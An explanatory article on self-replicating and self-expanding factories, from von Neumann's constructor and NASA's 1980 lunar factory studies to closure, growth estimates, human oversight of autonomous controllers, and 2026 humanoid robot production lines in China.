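# Machines that build machines: oversight of autonomous factories on Earth and the Moon

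## What does it mean for machines to build machines?

A car plant uses robots but does not make them. Its owner buys welding arms from one firm, presses and machine tools from another, and electricity from the grid. To double the plant's output, people have to order new equipment, pay for it and install it. Now suppose a plant's products included welding arms, machine tools and the solar panels that power them. Given raw material and a site, it could build a second plant, and the second could build a third, without anyone placing an order.

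Engineers have studied plants like this, mostly on paper, since the 1950s. A *self-replicating system* is a machine or factory that makes a complete working copy of itself, including the ability to copy. A *self-expanding factory* adds to its own capacity without necessarily making exact copies. Both start from a *seed*, the first set of machines that people deliver to a site. Such systems raise questions of control as well as engineering. People approve each expansion of an ordinary plant because they have to supply it, but a plant that supplies itself could expand without their approval.

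### Five behaviours

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the published record of a 1980 NASA summer study, lists five things that a self-replicating system may be able to do. The examples in the table are for an imagined plant that makes solar panels.

| Behaviour | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Production | The machine turns useful input into useful output and stays the same itself | The plant turns sand into panels for sale |
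| Replication | The machine makes a complete physical copy of itself | The plant builds a second plant |
| Growth | The machine adds to its own mass and keeps its original design | The plant adds more furnaces of the same type |
| Evolution | The machine becomes more complex as it adds, removes or changes its subunits | The plant adds a chip line that it did not have before |
| Repair | The machine works on itself without changing its number, designed mass or complexity | The plant replaces a worn bearing |

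An ordinary car plant carries out production and, with a maintenance crew, repair. The other three behaviours can occur separately. For example, a factory can grow a thousandfold without replicating. *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2016) proposes a space industry that begins with machines too simple to copy themselves, with each generation building a more advanced one. Such an industry might never replicate itself, even after it needs nothing from Earth, so a rule that covered only exact copying would not cover it.

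### Von Neumann's constructor

In his 1948 lecture *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, the mathematician John von Neumann showed that machines above a certain level of complexity can make machines at least as complex as themselves. This answered an old objection that machines can make only machines simpler than themselves, just as an assembly line can make a car but no number of cars could build an assembly line.

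Von Neumann imagined a machine in a reservoir where loose parts float in large numbers. About a dozen kinds of part are enough. The machine has three units:

- A constructor, A, builds any machine whose description it receives. Von Neumann called the description an instruction.
- A copier, B, duplicates any instruction without acting on it.
- A control unit, C, first makes A build the machine that the instruction describes, then makes B copy the instruction, and finally inserts the copy into the new machine and releases it.

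Call the three units together D, and write an instruction I<sub>D</sub> that describes D. A machine D that holds I<sub>D</sub> will then produce another D that holds I<sub>D</sub>:

D + I<sub>D</sub> → (D + I<sub>D</sub>) + (D + I<sub>D</sub>)

Hein and Baxter (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, write the general case of a machine building a machine as I<sub>b</sub> + M<sub>a</sub> → M<sub>b</sub>, meaning that machine *a*, given instructions for machine *b*, produces machine *b*. Replication is the special case in which the instructions describe machine *a* and the new machine receives a copy of them.

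The design also answers a second objection, that a machine with a full description of itself would need a description of the description, and so on forever. The instruction describes only D. The constructor follows it as a plan, and the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of this period, compares the result to a Lego kit that can read, follow and copy its own manual, which is also made of Lego.

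Von Neumann then extended the instruction to describe both D and another product, F, such as a car. The machine now copies itself and makes F. If an error occurs in the part of the instruction that describes F, the machine still copies itself, but its descendants make a different product, F′. In a factory, a faulty product design could therefore pass to every later copy while replication appeared normal.

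Von Neumann's proof settled the logic of self-replication but left out much of the engineering. His machine finds its parts ready-made, and as *From Idea to Reality* points out, the theory did not deal with fuel, energy or maintenance. How much of the work of replication a machine does depends heavily on how much it finds ready-made. Freitas and Gilbreath give the example of a row of robots that are finished except for one fuse each. The first working robot plugs a fuse into its neighbour, and there are now two working robots. In a sense the robot has replicated, but the factory that made the row did nearly all the work.

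### Closure and vitamin parts

*Closure* is the degree to which a system supplies its own matter, energy and information for building more of itself, so it measures how far the system has got beyond the fuse trick. For example, a small workshop with a furnace, a lathe, a robot arm, a computer and a roof of solar panels might have to build a second workshop out of the ground it stands on. It has matter closure if it can make every part of its own equipment. It has energy closure if the panels deliver enough power, in a usable form, for the whole job. It has information closure if the computer can direct every step, from digging to the final test. If any of the three is only partial, the workshop has to get what is missing from outside or the copying stops.

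Suppose the workshop can make everything except the computer's chips. It could add a chip-making machine, but that machine has parts of its own, and some of them may require further machines. The 1980 team pointed out that whether the list ever ends depends on *r*, the average number of new parts required to make each part. A design that starts with N parts grows to N(1 + r + r² + …). When *r* is one or more, the sum has no limit and the workshop can never make all of its own parts. When *r* is below one, the sum is N/(1 − r), so a design with 1,000 parts and an *r* of 0.5 ends with 2,000. The workshop must then also make enough of each part quickly enough.

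Most designers stop short of full closure and import the few parts that are hard to make on site, known as *vitamin parts*. Freitas and Gilbreath cite studies of space manufacturing that estimated attainable closure at 90 to 96%, which leaves 4 to 10% to ship from Earth: microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. Those studies covered plants that did not have to copy themselves, so the closure figures may be too high for a plant that does.

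The last few percent of a factory's needs are the hardest to meet locally. The 1980 team estimated that a lunar factory could get more than 90% of the material it needs by processing 2 to 14 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of product. Getting all of it would take 45 kilograms for a design that used only 18 chemical elements, and nearly 3,000 for one that used the 84 elements of American industry. Chips pose a different difficulty. *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping* calls nearly full closure "vastly easier" than full closure, because chip-making equipment is heavy to launch and would absorb much of the young industry's resources.

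Vitamins weigh little, but a workshop that can make everything except chips cannot finish a single working copy of itself without importing them. *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023) describes a probe that carries enough vitamins for 3,000 robots. The rest of each robot is made from asteroid material. The system has full closure until the stock of vitamins runs out, and unless someone sends more, that stock limits how many robots can exist.

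People can supply a factory with information by radio, but not with matter. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) proposes a factory that makes almost all the parts for its own growth but works under human direction. If the factory were on the Moon, its operators would probably work at many computers on Earth, and the number of operators would rise as the factory grew. The factory would stop expanding if they stopped working.

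Full information closure ends that dependence, because the *controller*, the software that decides what a factory builds and in what order, can then carry on without outside direction. People may still give orders, and the factory may still follow them, but it no longer halts when no orders come. Freitas and Gilbreath also considered an arrangement between the two extremes, in which a computer on the site runs the routine work and people supervise.

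### Knowing, judging and stopping

Once people no longer have to direct the system, their remaining role is to oversee it. That means knowing what the system makes, being able to judge it, and being able to stop it.

Each can fail while the others still work. A supervisor with a complete log of the 50,000 parts a workshop makes each day may still not know what the parts are for. An engineer who recognises a dangerous design can do nothing about it if the command link is down. A working off-switch is of little use to someone who hasn't noticed a problem. *Loss of oversight* means that people can no longer know what a system is making, or can no longer correct it in time. Delays matter more here than in an ordinary plant because the machines multiply. If a correction takes a year to arrive and the number of machines doubles every six months, there will be four times as many machines to correct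 by then.

The people who first proposed practical machines of this kind thought about control, some more than others. In *Artificial Living Plants*, the mathematician Edward F. Moore (1956) described a seashore machine that would take its materials from air, water and sand, run on sunlight, and assemble copies of itself. Its owners would harvest it like a crop, perhaps for magnesium or fresh water. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, identify this as the first known suggestion for a practical use. Moore calculated that one machine that reproduced every year would have more than a billion descendants after 30 years, and concluded that it could not be allowed to multiply indefinitely. He called for international controls and for allocating areas where the machines could grow. He also preferred exact copies to machines that could mutate, at least at first, because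 he considered them safer.

In a 1970 lecture, which Freitas and Merkle quote at length, the physicist Freeman Dyson imagined a machine that builds itself from desert rock, mainly silicon and aluminium, and produces electricity and the lines to carry it. Its descendants could generate a hundred times the power output of the United States. In Dyson's story, a law permits the machine to multiply provided that each copy stores a record of the original landscape and restores it if the site falls out of use. The lecture also describes an "egg machine" that a developing country could buy and grow into a complete set of basic industries. The seller's guarantee holds only if the buyer keeps people out of the construction area until growth is complete, though someone might want to inspect the machine during that time. In *The World, The Flesh, and the Devil*, which dates from 1972, Dyson (2002) asserts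 that the programs and their execution "will remain always under human control" but does not explain how.

NASA took up the subject through its administrator, Robert Frosch, who promoted Dyson's idea in a 1979 speech. That year a NASA working group compared two ways of making a million tons of solar cells on the Moon from a 100-ton payload. Machines that only made solar cells would need 6,000 years, while machines that also copied themselves would need fewer than 20. The leaders of the 1980 summer study still planned to avoid the topic because they thought it too controversial. Freitas and Merkle recount that Frosch joined the discussions in the third week and pressed for the topic to be included, and that four participants then formed their own team and designed a self-replicating lunar factory. Their design allowed outside commands to override the factory's control functions at any time.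 NASA's next leadership did not fund the plan.

### Why the Moon

Moore's machine would have competed with plants for sunlight, and Dyson expected that people might restrict such machines on Earth to protect the landscape or ecology. The Moon has no ecology to damage, and Dyson wrote that machines made of iron, aluminium and silicon need no water and can sustain themselves on sunlight and rock.

A lunar factory could use material that is already on the Moon, which engineers call *in-situ resource utilisation*. *Regolith*, the loose soil and broken rock that covers the Moon, is on average about 41% oxygen, 20% silicon, 13% iron and 7% aluminium by weight in the dark plains, according to the figures that the 1980 team used. By the same figures, carbon (about 100 parts per million), hydrogen (55) and copper (14) are scarce. A lunar design therefore has to favour common minerals and simple machines.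 *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) makes the same point, but it relies on material from asteroids to reach full matter closure and on nuclear power to run the factory through the lunar night, so sunlight and regolith may not be quite enough.

Labour is the other reason. On Earth a factory owner can choose between a robot and a worker, and the worker is often cheaper. A worker on the Moon needs air, water, shelter and a flight home, and faces hazards that a machine does not. Freitas and Gilbreath argued that this cost and danger justified automating a lunar factory as far as possible. Inspectors and repair crews would also stay off the site, so people on Earth would have to monitor, judge and stop the factory's work through instruments and radio links, some of which the factory might have built itself.

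## How would a factory on the Moon build more of itself?

NASA's 1980 summer study produced two designs. One is a single round factory that grows outward from its edge. The other is a factory that builds separate copies, which build further copies. Freitas and Gilbreath describe both and estimate their mass, power and computing. Later planners have often started from those estimates, sometimes only to reduce them.

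### Landing and paving

The growing factory starts as a 100-ton seed. A spacecraft first maps the landing area from orbit in enough detail to show objects a metre across, and the seed lands as near the middle of the mapped area as it can. Robots leave the landing pod and put up a small temporary solar array. They choose the exact building site with the main computer, set up three radio beacons (the minimum a robot needs to work out its position) and level the ground.

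Five paving robots then lay the floor. They focus sunlight on the levelled soil until it melts, and the melt hardens into flat slabs of basalt. Paving takes one working year, but once the floor is big enough, the robots move the computer to its centre and bury part of it to protect it from radiation and small impacts. They start on the solar roof and then install the machinery, beginning with the chemical plant. By the end of the year the seed has become a disc 120 metres across. A circle has the shortest edge for its area and keeps the distances inside short.

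The team chose a 100-ton seed partly because NASA expected to be able to land that much, roughly the payload of four Apollo missions, and partly because Frosch had already used the figure in speeches. Chemistry also set a lower limit. The smallest acid plant whose output still scales with its size weighs about a ton, and the seed carries two of 1.25 tons each, so a much smaller seed would need a new design.

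### From soil to machines

Mining robots, which resemble front loaders, dig a ring-shaped pit around the factory. They carry the soil to hoppers at the factory's edge and bring the waste back to fill the inner side of the pit. Paving robots can later cover the fill, so the factory expands as the pit moves outward.

The chemical plant would sort the soil into minerals with an electric field, then treat them with hydrofluoric acid to extract metals and other elements. The acid contains fluorine, which makes up less than 0.02% of the soil, so the plant would have to recover and reuse almost all of the fluorine.

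In the parts shop, solar furnaces melt aluminium, iron and basalt. A casting robot makes moulds, automatic machines fill them, and lasers finish the parts that must fit closely. The design avoids scarce elements where possible. For example, the wiring is aluminium wrapped in spun basalt, so it needs neither copper nor plastic. The shop also makes electronics, with about 3 tons of equipment planned for that work.

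Finished parts go to a warehouse. Assembly robots fit them together, and other robots inspect the results. Mobile robots then carry the new machines to the edge of the disc and install them, or use the parts for repairs. A lightweight roof of solar cells, called the canopy, stands 3 to 4 metres above the floor and expands with it.

The table gives the team's estimates for a seed that can make 100 tons of its own components in a working year.

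| Part of the seed | Mass (tons) | Power (kilowatts) |
|---|---|---|
| Radio beacons | 1 | no estimate |
| Paving robots | 12 | up to 10 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 | up to 10 |
| Chemical plant | 15.3 to 76.4 | 380 to 11,000 |
| Parts shop | 0.1 to 20.4 | 0.3 to 345 |
| Assembly, warehouse and transport | 6.1 to 7.2 | 56 to 76 |
| Main computer | 2.2 | 37 |
| Solar canopy | 22 | supplies the rest |
| Total | 63 to 146 | 470 to 11,500 |

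The team took 100 tons and 1.7 megawatts as nominal values. Most of the uncertainty lies in the chemical plant, which uses at least 80% of the power at both ends of the range. A disc 120 metres across receives about 15 megawatts of sunlight when the Sun is overhead, so a roof canopy of that size with 15% efficient cells would deliver about 2.3 megawatts. That would cover the nominal demand but fall far short of the highest estimate, in which the chemical plant needs 11 megawatts.

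The team also assumed a replication time of one year, then estimated what equipment a seed would need to achieve it. Freitas and Gilbreath call the numbers "only crude estimates" and the design a proof of principle.

### Forty factories from one

*Self-replicating systems* (von Tiesenhausen and Darbro, 1980), by two engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, describes the second design. A processing plant turns soil into bars, sheets and ingots, and a parts plant turns those into components. Some components go to a production facility, which makes goods for people to use. The others go to a "universal constructor", which builds another complete factory. Part of the constructor stays in place, sorts and loads components, and houses the master computer. The rest is a set of mobile machines that drive to the next site and build there. Depots between the stages hold stock, so a breakdown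 in one stage does not immediately stop the next.

In the main growth plan each unit builds three copies at the same time, then gives up copying and turns to production. The first unit builds 3, those build 9, and those build 27:

1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40

*Sequences Generated by Self-Replicating Systems* (Darbro and von Tiesenhausen, 1983) gives the general formula for the total number of units. If each unit makes *n* copies and copying ends after *m* generations, the total is (n<sup>m+1</sup> − 1)/(n − 1), which for three copies and three generations is 80/2, or 40. Darbro and von Tiesenhausen limited the number of copies per unit mainly because a defective copy becomes more likely with each additional copy.

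They also reported that building several copies at once had "little support", because it needs large flows of material and complicated programming. If each unit builds its three copies one after another, the field still reaches 40 units, but in nine steps instead of three. Without the limit on generations, the field would reach 326 units in the same nine steps.

The two designs need very different amounts of power. Forty seeds of the growing type would need 68 megawatts. For the copying design, the engineers assumed a central solar station of tens of gigawatts covering tens of square kilometres, which suggests that its units are much larger than the seeds. Each unit makes the solar equipment that its copies will need. At night the field could burn aluminium, magnesium or calcium in oxygen, using fuel it had made during the day.

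### The growth table

Suppose that every unit makes 100 tons of machinery a year, enough for one copy of itself. After T working years the number of units is

N = 2<sup>T−1</sup>

The exponent is T − 1 because the first year is spent unpacking. N units produce 100N tons a year. After 10 working years there are 2<sup>9</sup> (512) units, which produce 51,200 tons a year.

The team also worked out a "fast exponential" case in which all the units cooperate on the next one:

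T = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N

The second unit takes half a year, the third takes a third of a year, and so on, as if each unit did a full share of the work while it was still being built. If only finished units can work, each result arrives almost a year later.

| Working years | Calendar years | Units, simple doubling | Tons a year | Units, fast case | Tons a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
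| 5 | 10 | 16 | 1,600 | 83 | 8,300 |
| 10 | 20 | 512 | 51,200 | 12,367 | 1.2 million |
| 15 | 30 | 16,384 | 1.6 million | 1.8 million | 184 million |
| 18 | 36 | 131,072 | 13 million | 37 million | 3.7 billion |
| 20 | 40 | 524,288 | 52 million | 272 million | 27 billion |

In the fast case, the factory multiplies in size by about 2.7 each year instead of 2. Its *doubling time*, the time a system needs to double its number of machines or its capacity, falls from 12 months to a little over 8. This modest difference gives 24 times as many units after 10 working years. But by then the 12,367 units together would have to finish a new 100-ton unit every 43 minutes without getting in one another's way.

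One working year in the table equals two calendar years, presumably because the Sun is below the horizon half the time. Freitas and Gilbreath write that output could reach about a million tons a year in 10 years, but these are working years in the fast case, equal to 20 calendar years. They also put output after 18 years at more than 4 billion tons, roughly the output of all human industry at the time, while their table gives 3.7 billion. The printed formula for output, P = 100 log<sub>2</sub> N, is wrong. It gives 900 tons a year for 512 units, while the table gives 51,200 and follows P = 100N. Freitas and Zachary (1981) repeat the wrong formula in a conference paper on the growing factory.

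Available ground also limits growth. About 3 billion seeds would cover the whole Moon, and simple doubling would reach that number in about 65 calendar years, but crowding would start much earlier. Participants in the study calculated that square units packed on a plane can multiply exponentially for only four generations, one for each side. After that, the inner units have no free side to build on, and the number of units grows only as the square of time.

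The team replied that a factory can rearrange itself and keep channels open to its interior. That may work, but traffic across its edge would be heavy. A single disc with the area of 512 seeds would be 2.7 kilometres across. It would process 512 times as much soil as the seed through an edge 23 times as long, so each metre of edge would carry about 23 times as much. In the copying design, inner units that run out of soil could stop mining and assemble parts sent by outer units.

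### Who gives the orders

The main computer sits at the centre of the growing factory's disc and commands a computer in each sector, which commands the machines there. It schedules production, inspection and repair, and has to expand with the factory to stay in control of it. Freitas and Gilbreath estimated that a description of the whole seed would take 272 billion bits of memory, or 34 gigabytes, which an ordinary phone can now hold. Software that could run the site without help was a much greater demand than the memory.

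In the copying design, a constructor's master computer runs both the constructor and the new unit it is building. Once the new unit has a working control system of its own, the constructor transfers command to it. People could still override the controller from outside, but the team did not say how, or whether this would work on a large field.

People could also supervise either type of factory, control it directly from Earth, or live on the site and help. Freitas and Zachary focused on full autonomy because it was the hardest case technically.

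*Management and Control of Self-Replicating Systems* (von Tiesenhausen, 1982) divides the controller into an autonomous system, an external system and, where necessary, an intelligent system.

The autonomous system regulates the factory itself. It compares incoming signals with a fixed model of how the factory should behave and corrects any departure. A simple factory in unchanging surroundings might need no other control system. The external system deals with events outside the factory, such as unfamiliar ground at the next building site. It chooses among stored programs and ignores any signal below a set threshold, which filters out minor events. In an emergency, it raises the thresholds for all other signals until the response is complete. Von Tiesenhausen did not say whether an order from Earth would get through during that time.

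The intelligent system would learn, reason and make decisions in situations nobody had programmed for. Von Tiesenhausen allowed it only at the level of a whole field of factories, so that individual units would not work against each other. He also blocked its access to the autonomous system and let it only coordinate and amplify the work of the external system. The most capable software would therefore have no direct control over a factory's vital functions. He separated the two systems to keep the factory running, but the barrier might also limit the damage from bad decisions.

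His plan also keeps authority in one place. The first unit carries the master plan for the whole field, and each copy receives only the programs it needs for its work. The controller sets the field's rate of growth, reprograms units that have copied themselves incorrectly, and ends growth when the field reaches its planned capacity. People who want to change the plan would know which machine to address. But if that machine failed or its program became corrupt, no other unit would have the complete plan.

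Von Tiesenhausen specified how the machines would control one another but left the role of people open. His closing list of questions for further work includes how far, at what points, and in what form people should intervene in the three levels of organisation he described.

### Starting with less than a full factory

A 100-ton seed is expensive to land. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) estimated that just lifting enough mass to low Earth orbit would cost $4 billion at the prices of the time. It proposed landing a much smaller set of machines and letting it develop over about six generations.

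Their first set weighs 7.7 tons and uses 64 kilowatts. It has five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers, three humanoid robots and a power station. Together the printers make 4 kilograms of parts an hour, so they could match the mass of the whole set in about 80 days of continuous running. But the first lunar metals would be poor, so the next machines would have to be 2.5 times as heavy, which raises the time to 200 days. The second generation would be cruder than the first, like machinery of the 1700s, and later generations would gradually return to modern standards.

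| Generation | Who runs the machines | Electronics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operators on Earth or at a lunar outpost | Complete machines arrive from Earth |
| 2 | Remote operators | Electronics boxes arrive from Earth |
| 3 | Remote operators, with trials of autonomy | The Moon makes circuit boards, and Earth sends chips |
| 4 | Software under close supervision, with some remote operation | The Moon builds chip-making machines |
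| 5 | Software under loose supervision | The Moon makes its own chips |
| 6 | Software with nearly full autonomy | The Moon makes everything |

In this plan, people loosen their supervision in the fifth generation, at about the same time as the industry stops needing chips from Earth. Until then, they could slow its growth by withholding chips even if their commands failed.

Operators would see the result of each command about 2.5 seconds after sending it. Metzger and colleagues suggest that each operator work in a simulation of the site, and that the lunar robot copy what happens in the simulation as closely as it can. They expect this to work at first, but the number of operators would grow with the industry, which is one of their reasons for moving to autonomy.

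They modelled the plan in a spreadsheet with generations two years apart. In the slower case, people land a total of 12 tons and end with 156 tons of equipment and 60 humanoid robots. In the faster case, they land 41 tons and end with as much as 40,000 tons and 100,000 robots. The results depend heavily on the inputs. Cutting the share of time with sunlight from 70% to 40% reduces growth more than tenfold. If robots take three times as long to assemble machines, people must land 83 tons or extend the schedule. The model excludes the cost of developing the technology and paying the operators.

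Printing speed matters just as much. The model is based on 0.5 kilograms an hour for each printer, while commercial machines at the time printed 0.10 to 0.15. At those speeds, a generation could take as long as 10 years. Metzger and colleagues therefore suggest printing moulds and casting most parts, much as the 1980 team had planned.

Mikhail Shubov's *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* relies on conventional machine tools for similar reasons. A 25-ton machine that makes thin steel pipe produces its own mass in 2 days. For parts that pass through about five machines and assemblers, the equipment would take 12 to 20 days to produce its own mass. A 300-kilogram printer running at 0.1 kilograms an hour would need 125 days. Some printers have become much faster, and Shubov lists one rated at 3 to 9 kilograms an hour, but the average metal printer of 2017 produced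 only 6.3 cubic centimetres an hour, or about 50 grams of steel.

Shubov proposes a lunar factory that could start sooner because it would not have to run entirely on its own or make all of its own parts. Even so, guiding it would take tens of thousands of computers on Earth, and designing the system that shapes and assembles parts might take hundreds of thousands of expert-years. He calculates that a doubling time of under one year could produce a large colony within two decades.

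The two plans differ on solar cells. Metzger and colleagues rely on studies that found early lunar machines could make them. Shubov suspects the work is too delicate for a lunar base, because a cell needs layers of semiconductor less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick. He would send bare cells from Earth and cover them with lunar glass. Cells available in 1989 delivered 1,700 watts per kilogram, so a 1.7-megawatt seed would need only about a ton of them.

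The engineer Alex Ellery would avoid the problem by using other sources of power. In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, he argues that solar cells are the main source of power in space out of habit. Mirrors could instead focus sunlight on a metal plate, heating it until it gives off electrons, which a cooler plate would collect as current. Shubov puts the efficiency of such converters at 5 to 10% in general, so the mirrors would have to be large.

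Ellery also proposes building nuclear reactors from lunar materials, modeled on the Magnox, an early British reactor that runs on natural uranium. Average soil in the dark plains contains less than one part per million of uranium, so machines would have to process more than a million tons of soil for each ton of fuel, or find richer deposits.

Ellery doubts that today's language models are suited to controlling machines in the physical world, because they have no direct contact with it through sensors and motors. He expects a self-replicating probe to need a capable AI whose makers have restricted its wider abilities so that it cannot do harm.

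### What still has to come from Earth

The studies behind the estimate of 90 to 96% closure date from around 1980, when researchers were discussing the idea. According to *Space Solar Power Review Vol 13 Num 1&2*, workshops held by the Space Studies Institute in Princeton in 1978 and 1979 led to a plan to build solar power satellites with partly self-reproducing factories. None of these studies tested closure on a working plant.

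A small share of imports also becomes a large mass as the factory grows. If 4 to 10% of the material for new machines comes from Earth, the first 100-ton copy needs 4 to 10 tons. After 10 working years of simple doubling, the factory produces 51,200 tons a year. If all of that went into further copies, Earth would have to send 2,000 to 5,100 tons a year, or 20 to 51 times the mass of the original seed. Metzger and colleagues modelled an industry that never makes its own chips. The mass of imported chips alone grew exponentially, and launching them became too expensive within a few decades.

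They propose building chip factories on the Moon, but this is the weakest part of their plan. They expect lunar robots to build the heavy equipment "as easily as human workers build them on Earth" after a couple of decades of progress in robotics. The 1980 design included only 3 tons of electronics equipment, on the assumption that a much smaller shop would be enough. If neither approach works, the supply of chips from Earth will limit how fast the factory can grow.

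Scarce elements cause a similar difficulty, and the 1980 team had a way to measure it. For each element, Freitas and Zachary define an extraction ratio, the mass of soil that a factory must process to make one kilogram of product:

R = O / (E × I)

O is the element's share of the product, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction that the plant recovers, which the team took as 0.93. If a machine is half iron and the soil is 13% iron, as it is in the dark plains, R is about 4, so each kilogram of machine takes 4 kilograms of soil to supply its iron. If 1% of the machine is copper, which makes up about 14 parts per million of the soil, R is roughly 750, so supplying the copper takes roughly 750 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine. Replacing copper wire with aluminium therefore saves far more digging than any improvement in the excavators could.

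The team proposed that designers find missing parts by going through the parts list repeatedly, adding a machine to fill each gap and then checking that machine's own parts. Freitas and Gilbreath wrote that no one knew how small a machine economy could be and still supply itself.

### From paper to hardware

The 1980 study proposed developing the factory on Earth in four phases, which are a useful measure of progress. In phase A, a robot assembles a duplicate of itself from ready-made parts, copies its program into the duplicate and switches it on. The duplicate must then build a third robot, to prove that it can also copy itself. In phase B the robot also makes other products. In phase C it receives only metal bars, sheets and ingots, so it has to make its own parts and the machines that make them. In phase D it starts from soil. Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro laid out a 20-year development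 and demonstration programme.

Engineers have built pieces of such a system. By 1959 researchers had made simple devices that could copy themselves in very special surroundings, with prepared parts nearby. In 1980 the Japanese company Fujitsu Fanuc announced a plant where 100 people would supervise robots making other robots. Freitas and Zachary reported that the company expected sales to more than quadruple in five years while the workforce only doubled. Such a plant automates much of the assembly in phases A and B, but other firms still supply its materials.

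Work on lunar equipment has concentrated on the first steps of production. NASA and its partners built excavators and paving machines and tried them in the field. In 2008 and 2010, on the Hawaiian volcano Mauna Kea, they tested chemical plants that extract oxygen from soil, one type using hydrogen and another using carbon at high temperature. The excavators were much lighter than the 1980 team had expected. Metzger and colleagues allow 0.35 tons for a set of five, compared with 4.4 tons for the mining robots in the 1980 design. But they described these basic oxygen systems as the only lunar chemical plants that NASA had field-tested, and more complex processes still had to be adapted from industry on Earth.

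The later steps of the chain are refining several metals from lunar soil at one site, turning them into machine parts, and using those parts to build another refinery. These steps exist mainly as designs. *Guided Self Replicating Factory* states that nobody had built a self-replicating factory by 2021, and Shubov conceded that building one might require technologies that are centuries away. Some companies took up the goal again in 2026.

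## How much of this can factories and lunar projects do today?

In September 2026 two Chinese companies opened production lines for humanoid robots, and one of them uses its own robots to move parts around the plant. Most of the figures about these lines come from their owners. SpaceX, the American rocket company, told investors in August that it wants robots to build factories on the Moon. Those factories are still only plans, and so far engineers have tested the processes behind them in laboratories and at test sites on Earth.

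### A robot every ten minutes

UBTECH, a robot maker from Shenzhen, began production at a plant in the southern Chinese city of Liuzhou on 12 September. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot mass-production plant put into operation in Liuzhou, China* (2026) and Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) both give its capacity as 10,000 humanoid robots a year and its rate as one every ten minutes. At that rate, 10,000 robots take about 1,670 hours, or 208 eight-hour days. The line would make more than 52,000 a year if it ran day and night, so the stated capacity fits a plant with one daily shift better than one that runs unattended.

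On that shift, two of UBTECH's own models, the Cruzr Y1 and the Cruzr S2, work with human operators to unstack and stack goods, load equipment and carry material. *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory* (Kanchwala, 2026) lists the equipment for final assembly: collaborative robot arms, driverless vehicles, rotating worktables and power-assist manipulators. A power-assist manipulator carries the weight of a heavy part while a worker guides it into place, so people probably still fit many of the parts. The humanoids mostly move goods and materials, while people and more conventional machines do the building, although UBTECH calls this robots building robots.

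UBTECH and the German company Siemens developed software that schedules the work, directs deliveries of material and monitors quality. The system records which parts and batches went into each robot by serial number, so an engineer who finds a bad joint can trace the other robots that may have one. Every assembled robot goes through more than four hours of tests. At the full rate, at least 24 robots would be in testing at any moment, and the plant's automated warehouse, which holds 112, would be full in less than 19 hours.

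The work Gasgoo and Kanchwala describe is handling, assembly, testing and storage, so motors, gears and chips presumably arrive finished. UBTECH's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) states that the Cruzr Y1 runs on Chinese computing chips. MERICS's *UBTech*, a short comment from a German institute that studies China, states that UBTECH also fits components from the American chipmaker Texas Instruments. Texas Instruments has bought UBTECH's Walker S2 humanoids for its chip plants. If the robots prove useful there, they will help make parts for later robots. For now, MERICS describes UBTECH's partnerships with large technology companies as pilots and concept tests.

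The robots are also slow. UBTECH said in January 2026 that its Walker S2 was at most half as efficient as a human worker. The company hopes to reach 80% of human efficiency by 2027.

Demand may limit the plant's output before its machinery does. UBTECH sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size* (2026), and 921 in the first half of 2026. The Liuzhou line could build those 921 in 154 hours, or about 19 eight-hour shifts. Gasgoo also gives a much larger figure for the same half-year, 16,123 humanoids sold, most of which must be small models. If the other 15,202 account for the 32.7 million yuan that UBTECH reports for its simpler humanoids, they brought in about 2,150 yuan (roughly $310) each, compared with about 640,000 yuan for each full-size robot, including services.

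UBTECH has kept its production target of 10,000 robots a year. RoboFab, Agility Robotics' American plant, has a stated target of 10,000 humanoids a year. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, puts RoboFab's actual output in April at about 150 to 500 a year.

### Two other approaches

XPENG, an electric car maker, has built a heavily automated production line for its IRON humanoid robots, which will not work on the line themselves, at least at first. Xinhua's *XPeng starts humanoid robot production line, targets mass production by year-end* (2026) describes the launch on 8 September, when one robot went through automated final assembly and walked off the end of the line. XPENG says that more than 80% of the core processes are automated. Most humanoid makers still assemble small batches partly by hand, so this line would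 be a considerable advance if it ran at volume.

By early December, XPeng had not begun mass production of its IRON humanoid robot. Gasgoo's *XPENG Robot Production Line Officially Activated* (2026) gave the end of 2026 as the start date, but on 25 November the chief executive, He Xiaopeng, gave January 2027 instead, according to TechNode's *XPeng plans January production of IRON humanoid robot* (2026). The company reported that a first unit had passed production validation, and Eastmoney's *小鹏机器人将于2027年1月正式量产* (2026) mentions more than 600 AI quality checks on the assembly line. *XPeng's IRON Humanoid Is Heading to the Factory Floor* (Faisal, 2026) gives a full-capacity rate of one robot every two and a half minutes. That would be 48,000 robots in a year of 2,000 working hours, but it is a design rate for a line that has barely started.

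XPENG's IRON robot will first work in the company's showrooms, greeting customers and explaining cars. Gasgoo's *XPENG IRON Production Set for January 2027, Official Debut Slated for Q2* (2026) reports that, according to XPENG's chief executive, the robot cannot work in the rain, its hands are at an early stage, and it is best at stable, repetitive tasks. The project also requires a great deal of human work away from the production line, and nearly 10,000 engineers and production staff from XPENG's car business have supported the robot's development.

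XPENG describes its technology as fully self-developed, and each IRON uses three of XPENG's own Turing chips. Owning a chip's design brings a plant closer to information closure but not to matter closure, because a chip factory still has to make the chip.

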